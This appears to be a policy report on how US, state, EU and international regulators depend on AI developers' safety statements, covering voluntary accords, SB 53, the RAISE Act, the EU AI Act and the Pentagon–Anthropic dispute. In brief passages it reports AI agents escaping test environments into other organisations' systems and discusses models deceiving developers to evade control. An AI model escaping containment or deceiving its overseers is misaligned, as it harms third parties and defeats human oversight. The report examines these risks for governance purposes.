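Trump told reporters that he would consult the industry and then appoint someone to oversee the agreement, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. Five days later he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as White House AI czar. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he has experience of holding companies to what they tell investors. He leads a new "Super Intelligence Force" whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

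NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) quotes Trump as writing that the group would keep America in the lead and coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others. The tasks he announced do not include overseeing the companies. An official whose job is to help an industry stay ahead may be slow to announce that one of its leading companies has broken a promise.

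The accord set no dates, but some followed in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. From 1 January, anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* attributes the auditor deadline to the government's task force, which had met the companies. If so, officials have begun to press for something specific, which they did not do with the 2023 commitments.

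The name alone will not show whether the audit is any good. The deadline for hiring auditors also comes before the date for the control standards, so the companies will choose their auditors before settling what the auditors should measure. They can apparently choose any evaluators they like, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) observed. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the accord's treatment of auditors a giant loophole, since somebody has to check the auditors too. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. But the problem is real, because a company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that has never examined a frontier model.

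### Who checks, who sees the results and what follows a breach

| | 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Company staff and outside experts look for dangerous abilities in models | Company staff check the controls, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator |
| Who sees the results | The public, through a report on each significant new model within scope | A committee of the company's own board |
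| What follows a breach | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

The 2026 accord provides for more checking than the 2023 pledges. In 2023 the companies promised to test their models, but nobody was to check whether they did. In 2026 they promised that an outsider would examine their controls, though the accord does not say when or how often. They also promised that their own monitoring would cover training as well as deployment, which matters because several of the recent break-ins happened during tests.

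The accord is weaker on publication than the companies' 2023 pledges, in which they promised to publish reports that included an account of their safety tests. TechSpot noted that the accord does not appear to compel them to publish what their evaluators find. The government accepted a promise of more evidence about safety without securing any right to see it, so a damning audit could go no further than the board committee. Officials would hear of it only if the company chose to tell them, some other law required it or an employee leaked it.

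Officials get an early look at some models through the separate voluntary testing scheme that Trump created in June 2026. A table on Goryachev's personal blog lists Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as participants. If the list is complete, xAI and Nvidia have signed the accord without giving the government this early access.

Neither text specifies what happens when a company breaks its promise. No clause removes the company from the list of signatories, requires it to admit the failure or lets anyone demand a remedy. General law still applies, so a company that deceives consumers about its safety practices may violate consumer-protection law whether or not it signed. But a company that openly abandons its promise deceives nobody by doing so, and nothing in either text prevents it.

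### The argument over voluntary measures

Wildeford offers perhaps the most thorough defence of pledges in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, though he also thinks they will soon be inadequate. He argues that premature rules can do real damage, and cites the National Environmental Policy Act as an example. Congress meant the act to protect the environment, but full reviews under it sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean-energy projects. Rules for AI would have to deal with harms that researchers barely understand, using safeguards that are themselves new.

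Wildeford sees pledges as a normal stage in making law. Airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and these practices later became the basis of federal aviation rules. AI companies wrote their own policies, then made joint promises to the White House and at the 2024 Seoul summit. Legislators can eventually require whatever has worked. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the 2026 accord on similar grounds, telling Rugaber and colleagues that it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

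This argument holds only if someone outside the companies learns from the trial. After a year of voluntary audits, legislators would want to know how much access the auditors needed, what the audits cost and which problems they missed. If only six board committees see those answers, Congress will know little more than it does now about how to write an audit law.

Wildeford also argues that a broken pledge can have legal effect. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often considers what similar companies do. If most leading developers hire outside auditors, a developer that did not may find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. Pledges could therefore raise the standard even for companies that never signed them. But this effect comes only after someone has suffered harm and sued. Vague promises also weaken it, because a court can establish whether a company hired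 an auditor much more easily than whether its controls were "robust".

But Wildeford also points out that companies can easily back out of their pledges. Google announced in 2018, after protests by its employees, that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2021 it took part in a $1.2 billion contract with Israel that suggested a move back towards national-security work, and in 2025 it dropped the commitment, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical situation. Wildeford allows that the change may have been justified, but a government that had relied on the pledge would have had no say in it.

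Competition makes backing out more likely, and Wildeford compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each earn 3 if both take full precautions and 1 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Each developer then earns more by cutting corners, whether its rival is careful (5 instead of 3) or not (1 instead of 0), so both end up with 1 instead of 3. Signing a joint pledge doesn't change these payoffs. A guaranteed penalty of more than 2 for cutting corners would, because a developer that cut corners would then earn less than 3 if its rival was careful and less than 0 if not.

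Without a penalty, the companies might still cooperate if they expected to compete for years and could see each other's conduct. A developer that cut corners would gain 2 this year, but its rival would respond by cutting corners too, and the developer would then lose 2 in every later year. This is a more precise version of Trump's hope that the companies will police each other. Such cooperation depends on rivals noticing when a company cuts corners, which confidential audits make harder, and on the race lasting long enough for the later losses to matter.

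Other critics doubt that promises can work at all while the race continues. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. He reasoned that the public bears the harm from developers' unsafe decisions, and that a promise doesn't change this. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" when the consequences of incidents would grow as models improved.

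Wildeford's last objection is that AI is improving too fast for a slow trial of voluntary measures. Aviation had decades to turn habits into law, and its accidents, though terrible, were survivable for society. He cites the 1911 collapse of a Pennsylvania dam, which killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. An AI disaster might be too large to learn from in that way. His objection is a strong argument against waiting for the voluntary stage to end before passing laws, but a weaker one against pledges themselves, which can start while legislators are still drafting.

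Pledges do harm if they persuade people that new laws are no longer needed. According to Basu, two people close to the 2026 accord drew opposite conclusions from it. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership.

### Whether the pledges displaced any rules

The companies said in the 2023 text that their pledge would last until regulation took effect, which is direct evidence that it served in place of a rule. But the text does not show that officials gave up a rule in exchange, and Biden issued his executive order three months later.

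The 2026 accord records no such exchange either. The signatories wrote that it might "make sense to codify these steps" over time, but the text does not commit the government to hold off on rules until then. According to Basu, the accord made self-regulation Washington's formal response to the recent safety failures. Like Duball's report, Basu's account describes the resulting policy but does not show that Trump would have chosen differently without the companies' promises.

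Trump would probably not have regulated AI companies even without the accord, since his remarks that day suggest that he had already decided against it. Before the accord was announced, he promised not to limit AI's development or support calls for "guardrails". Vance also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

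Congress, by contrast, had proposals to consider. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). By then, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had produced a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, and the White House (2026) had proposed a National Policy Framework for AI, but neither was yet law.

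House Speaker Mike Johnson, who has great influence over which bills reach a vote, announced the accord alongside Trump. He said that people needed to provide oversight and transparency, and "that's what these leaders are going to do", according to Scribner and colleagues. If Johnson holds back a bill because he believes this, he will be relying on the companies in the full sense. He did not link the accord to any bill in those remarks, so the claim that it displaced legislation is an inference.

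## Laws, approvals and purchases that rest on company documents

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier AI models, but California, New York and the European Union each have one. These laws turn several of the companies' voluntary promises into duties, and officials can fine a company that breaks them. The company still writes most of the documents officials read. Officials also depend on company documents when they approve a corporate reorganisation or buy a model.

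| Instrument | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | The company, in its own safety framework | A state office reviews incident reports, but nobody has to check the rest | The state attorney general, through a court: up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | The company, subject to rules from a new state office | The new office | The office and the state attorney general: up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
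| The EU AI Act, with fines for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | EU legislators and a Code of Practice, though companies set many of their own risk limits | The European Commission, and outside evaluators whom companies hire | The Commission: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| The OpenAI approvals of October 2025 | OpenAI and two attorneys general, by negotiation | A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board | The attorneys general, through the courts |
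| Pentagon purchases of AI models | The Pentagon and the developer, in a contract | The Pentagon and cloud companies, which test each model | The Pentagon, by excluding the supplier, subject to the courts |

### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before. It was the first US law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

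A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law lists ten matters the framework must address, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The company decides how dangerous is too dangerous and which safeguards are good enough, because the law specifies neither.

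A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, so a strict framework carries more legal risk than a vague one. Suppose one developer promises four weeks of outside testing for every model, but the testing lasts only three. Another promises outside tests "where appropriate" and arranges none. The first has clearly broken the law and the second probably hasn't, even though its models had less testing. A developer can also loosen its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

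The law concerns only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. A false claim about whether a chatbot is safe for children would normally fall outside SB 53, though other laws might cover it.

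Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's servers and steals its data, but nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. The developer would probably have to report this only if the agent had also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

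Lawmakers had considered a broader definition of an incident for SB 53, but late changes to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly. The law leaves reporting most near misses to the company's discretion, although these reports are often the most useful to a regulator because they reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt.

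### One false statement under SB 53

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue releases a model large enough for SB 53 to cover. The developer's framework promises that an outside team will test each model's safeguards against helping to make biological weapons. The team finds a way past the safeguards but runs out of time to finish its tests. In the transparency report that SB 53 requires by the time of release, the company writes that the team completed its tests and found no serious weakness.

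SB 53 prohibits any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also prohibits a large developer from making such a statement about whether it follows its framework. The sentence about the outside team breaks both prohibitions. The law doesn't define "materially", but a court would probably ask whether the truth would have mattered to someone using the report. A known way past the safeguards plainly would have mattered.

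The company's best defence is an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". The employee who wrote the report might have misread an email and sincerely believed that the team had finished its tests. Her mistake might be reasonable if she had sent the team her draft and it had raised no objection, but probably not if she had never asked. SB 53 can therefore punish a careless error as well as a lie. However, if the team had finished its tests but missed the weakness, the company could repeat the team's findings without breaking the law.

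Someone also has to discover the falsehood. The Office of Emergency Services has no duty to compare the report with what the team found, and SB 53 gives it no power to demand the team's notes. According to another analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. An auditor would have had a good chance of noticing that the team never finished, but the law that Newsom signed does not require these audits.

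The state would more likely learn the truth from an employee. SB 53 bars a developer from retaliating against employees who report a violation to the attorney general, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The outside testers, who know most about what went wrong, have less protection because lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower provisions before passing it, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill's final changes.

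The company could also black out parts of its report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It would have to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It would also have to keep the full text for five years, which at least preserves evidence for an investigator who already has reason to look.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. He could argue that the company committed two violations, by making a false statement and by failing to follow its framework, and ask for $2 million. The law doesn't specify how many violations a company commits if it repeats a false sentence in ten documents. It also doesn't give him the power to take the model off the market. Late in the legislative process, lawmakers cut the maximum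 penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception.

If the same company had revenue of $400 million, it would still be breaking the law, because the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer. But the penalty clause mentions only large developers, so the attorney general would have to use another law to punish it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Until then, a developer's false statement may break California's law but cannot break New York's.

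The amendments to New York's RAISE Act brought it much closer to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that large developers must publish safety frameworks, and that New York now identifies those developers by revenue instead of computing power. The biggest difference in developers' duties is New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The deadline gives officials more time to limit the harm, but the first report will contain more guesses because the company may not yet know how the incident began.

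New York will also have an office whose main job is to administer the law, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services mainly deals with disasters. The New York office will sit within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, and it can write detailed rules. Davis Polk notes that both this office and the attorney general will be able to enforce parts of the act. Large developers will pay for the oversight through assessments. This matters because an office with its own staff and income can read every framework and notice when two companies use the same words for different tests.

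New York gave up some ways of catching false statements. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The attorney general will be able to sue over false statements and missing reports for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from the $10 million and $30 million the legislature originally passed. Someone harmed by a false statement could not sue under the act because it creates no private right of action, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

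The federal government opposes both state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would need to persuade a court, or Congress would need to act. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal rule on incident reports if that rule is at least as strict as its own. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rule also breaks SB 53.

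### What developers give the European Commission

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such risk. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties have applied since August 2025, though providers have longer to comply for models already on the market at that time. The Commission, the EU's executive body, could not impose fines until 2 August 2026.

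The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, details how a company can meet these duties. A company that signs its safety and security chapter promises to send the Commission an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of completing it. The company must also submit a report on each model by the time of release, though it can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report and is acting in good faith. The report describes the tests and safeguards and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

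The Code also requires outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe, or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. But SB 53 only requires a company to disclose how far it involved outsiders. Both the Code and SB 53 let each company set the level of risk it will accept. Under the Code, the Commission gets a much fuller explanation of that choice than the public does, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

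Signing the Code is voluntary, but a signatory can use it to demonstrate that it complies with the act. The Commission then focuses on whether the company is keeping the Code's commitments, and can take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the act and must show that its own methods are adequate. In 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

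These benefits make signing itself a kind of representation. An official may reasonably expect a signatory's documents to be in order and spend more time on companies that have not signed. This saves effort if careful companies are more likely to sign, but if careless ones sign just as readily to attract less attention, the official will spend that time on the wrong companies.

### The Commission's powers to question, test and fine

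The Commission does not have to accept what a developer submits. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have the developer withdraw or recall it. American officials have no comparable right to test a model.

*Article 101* lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the act's rules, fails to take a measure the Commission has required, or refuses access to a model for an evaluation. The Commission can also fine a developer that ignores a request for information or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". A developer could therefore be fined for misleading the Commission about a model even if the model met every safety requirement.

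Suppose the company with the unfinished biological tests receives a request from the Commission for all the outside team's findings. It sends 40 accurate pages but leaves out the page describing how to bypass the safeguards. In California, the attorney general would need to argue that the company had made a misleading statement. The Commission would need to show only that the answer was incomplete and that the company left out the page intentionally or negligently. It could do so by comparing the reply with the company's files.

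A separate rule covers misleading answers to national authorities and to the private bodies that certify some AI products. Its maximum fine is lower, starting at €7.5 million, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*. A frontier developer that misleads the Commission about a general-purpose model risks the larger fine, though news reports sometimes confuse the two.

California's maximum penalty of $1 million would not deter a lie worth $500 million, even if the lie were certain to be detected. For a company with $20 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum EU fine is $600 million. Even if the Commission always imposed the maximum, the expected fine would exceed the $500 million gain only if it caught more than five in six such lies.

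### The research exemption

The AI Act generally exempts research. Its definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Another provision exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. These exemptions are meant to let people experiment without first completing a regulator's paperwork. They become a problem when a frontier developer uses a powerful model inside the company for months before releasing it.

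Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and its engineers spend April looking for flaws, which is research on almost any reading. In May the company gives the model to all its programmers, who use it to write software the company sells, and in September it releases the model publicly. The developer could argue that the model was still in development from May to September, since staff were finding and fixing problems as they worked.

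The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports a stricter reading. It treats a model as being on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system that the provider sells or puts into service. Models used for purely internal processes are exempt only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, and the model poses no systemic risk. The most capable models pose systemic risk under the act, so their developers cannot use the exception. On this reading, the provider's duties for the model began in May, at least if some of the programmers were in the EU. If they all worked in San Francisco, the Commission would have a weaker case.

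Tests that go wrong are harder to classify. In 2026 several developers' AI agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. A developer could say it was only conducting research, but a regulator could reply that an agent attacking a real company's servers is operating in real-world conditions, whatever the developer intended. Whether the act covers such tests will affect the EU's inquiries into those incidents. It also affects what officials can demand to know, and a developer that believes the act does not yet apply to its model has little reason to volunteer a report.

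Even with the exemption, the Commission can learn about a model before its release. A developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the systemic-risk threshold. Since developers plan large training runs in advance, the notification can come while training is still under way. But it mainly establishes that the model exists, and does not include the tests and safeguards that a later model report would describe.

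### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

SB 53 and the AI Act leave each company to decide who within it can stop a release. The terms OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware in October 2025 are more specific on that point, though they bind only OpenAI. OpenAI needed the two states' attorneys general not to oppose its reorganisation, because they oversee charitable assets and a nonprofit controlled the business.

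Under those terms, the nonprofit can appoint and remove the new company's directors. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can review how OpenAI develops and releases models, require extra safeguards, and halt a release.

The Delaware announcement also describes how the committee would stay informed. Its chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, plus any additional information about safety and security. These terms are meant to address a common problem in corporate oversight, that directors can object only to what they know about.

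Suppose tests place a new model just below the level at which OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards. The framework allows managers to release it, but the committee could still stop them, for instance because it thinks the tests were too short. The committee is therefore a stronger check than the framework alone. But most of what it knows about those tests will come from the company's own staff. If they have made an honest mistake or left something out, the committee may approve the release based on wrong or incomplete information, just as an outside official would.

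Both states kept some oversight. Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant governance changes, and California's gets similar notice of a change of control or mission. Neither office would learn from these notices about an argument over a particular model, so the committee could become passive without either office knowing. If the committee never halted a release, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether every model was safe or the committee wasn't looking hard enough.

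If California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, found that OpenAI had left out something material, he could argue in court that his non-objection no longer held. That is potentially a much bigger threat than a $1 million fine, but it is also much harder to carry out. By the time he discovered the omission, investors would have bought shares in the reorganised company, and a judge might hesitate to undo a transaction that so many other people had relied on.

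### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that does not want to depend on a developer can also stop buying from it. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, stopped buying from Anthropic in early 2026. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether it acted lawfully.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic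 to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

As part of Anthropic's argument, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. Developers usually gain from what they say about safety, but this statement put a large contract at risk, which makes it stronger evidence of what Anthropic believed. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but he would not let a supplier's judgement limit what the military could lawfully do. Evidence that Anthropic was sincere about its limits may even have given the Pentagon reason to worry that the company would try to enforce them.

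On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier to protect its systems from sabotage or similar interference. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued in a memorandum that the military would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war.

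The Pentagon did not have to take Anthropic's word on whether it could do that. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed model does not change by itself, and updating it means replacing it with a newly trained one. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before using it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Lin noted that the Pentagon's records contained no explanation of why this testing would fail to reveal hidden biases.

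By the time Lin ruled on 27 August 2026, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other company's model. It now argued only that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of how the company had criticised the government in the press. Lin held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech. She also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract and written, "I think we are very close here."

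In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld a separate designation, which Hegseth had made under another law, by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority focused on what Claude might refuse to do. Anthropic acknowledges that it trains restrictions into its models, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in a current overseas operation. The majority thought this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

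The evidence on those incidents is less clear than the majority's summary suggests. Lin said that Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began with an Anthropic executive's remark to a software supplier, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Neither incident suggests sabotage, but a military commander might reasonably care about an unexpected refusal even if nobody intended harm, and tests before deployment cannot cover every request soldiers will make in a war.

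Differences between the two laws also help explain the rulings. The law Lin applied concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law before the appeals court refers to "any person" and adds "otherwise manipulate". An American company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks fits the second description more easily than the first. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that the government stressed that the two designations were distinct when it told the appeals court to disregard Lin's ruling.

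Supporters of the Pentagon think Lin gave too little weight to its operational needs. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that uncertainty arises whenever an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If developers fear such punishment, they may become less willing to tell the military about a model's weaknesses, and the Pentagon would then have less reliable information from its remaining suppliers.

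If the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions, Anthropic in turn would have had to trust it to obey them, because the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing its usage terms. Neither side had a good way to check the promise about future conduct that the other was asking it to rely on.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive branch since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of the systems the second law covers, even though Lin has struck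 down the wider ban.

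## How company statements enter international agreements and reports

Most governments have no frontier developer on their territory. They cannot fine a developer under California's SB 53 or read the unredacted reports that the European Commission receives, and few could test a frontier model themselves. They learn about developers' safety practices mainly from other governments, summit declarations and expert reports.

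Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework. Ministers in its home country praise the framework at a summit, a panel of experts counts it in a report, and an official in a third country cites that report. The official may never have spoken to the developer or opened the framework, and may believe something the developer never said, even if nobody in the chain was dishonest.

### The Seoul commitments

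On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary promises, whose text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine were American, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The others included Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu AI of China. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

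The companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models, to be accountable for developing and deploying them safely, and to be "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, including governments. Each company was to show how it had done this by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The most demanding promise was that a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep its risks below certain thresholds. These were the levels at which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable unless it could adequately reduce the risk.

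Suppose a company decides that a model must not help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, and its tests show that a new model can. The company could add filters that block such requests, judge that the remaining risk is below its threshold, and release the model. It would have to abandon the model only if it concluded that no safeguard was good enough. The company itself sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the safeguards.

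The thresholds were supposed to match any relevant international agreements, which could have given the companies an outside standard. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Until those countries finished, each company set its own threshold, though its home government could contribute "as appropriate".

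The commitments also give some governments more information than others. Companies would tell the public how they were keeping their promises, unless this would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets. They would share more detail with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they are based. The 16 original signatories were based in only six countries: the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Other governments, including that of Britain, which co-hosted the summit, would get only the public version unless a company chose to trust them with more.

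British officials had already seen that a summit promise could take time to produce information. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers agreed to let outsiders test their systems before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's safety institute this access. The institute now tests leading models before release, but a foreign official who read only the Bletchley announcement could have wrongly assumed that all four developers had given access by the following spring.

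The deadline for the Seoul frameworks also passed with little government scrutiny. At the February 2025 Paris summit, participating organisations hastily arranged presentations of company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. Ministers who stayed at the official venue would have had little chance to question the companies about the frameworks. Academics and campaigners have since scored how well the companies kept their Seoul promises.

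The companies reserved the right to change their approach, provided they published their reasons. Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the developers that published or updated fuller versions of their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Officials who consult only the 2024 text will miss these changes, and a framework from 2025 may no longer be in force.

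### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot* (2024), the G7 then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to find ways to "monitor" whether companies that had chosen to follow the code were doing so. In February 2025, the OECD launched a voluntary questionnaire that asks every company the same questions.

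The questions cover seven areas, which CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists:

- how the organisation identifies risks
- information security
- transparency
- governance
- content authentication, such as ways to show that an image came from an AI system
- research on AI safety
- work that advances human and global interests

The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Fujitsu, NTT (a Japanese telecommunications company) and some advisory and educational institutions. A second version of the questionnaire is open to a wider range of organisations, including those that use advanced AI systems but do not develop them.

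The OECD publishes each report in full but does little to monitor the companies. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance". If a company writes that outside experts attack each of its models before release, the OECD will confirm that the company answered the question but will not check the claim with the experts.

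Each organisation has to attest that its answers are true "to the best of their knowledge at the time of submission", so the answers can be sincere but wrong, and they can go out of date. The OECD may ask for more during the year, but organisations have to complete the questionnaire only once a year, and a developer could release several models in that time.

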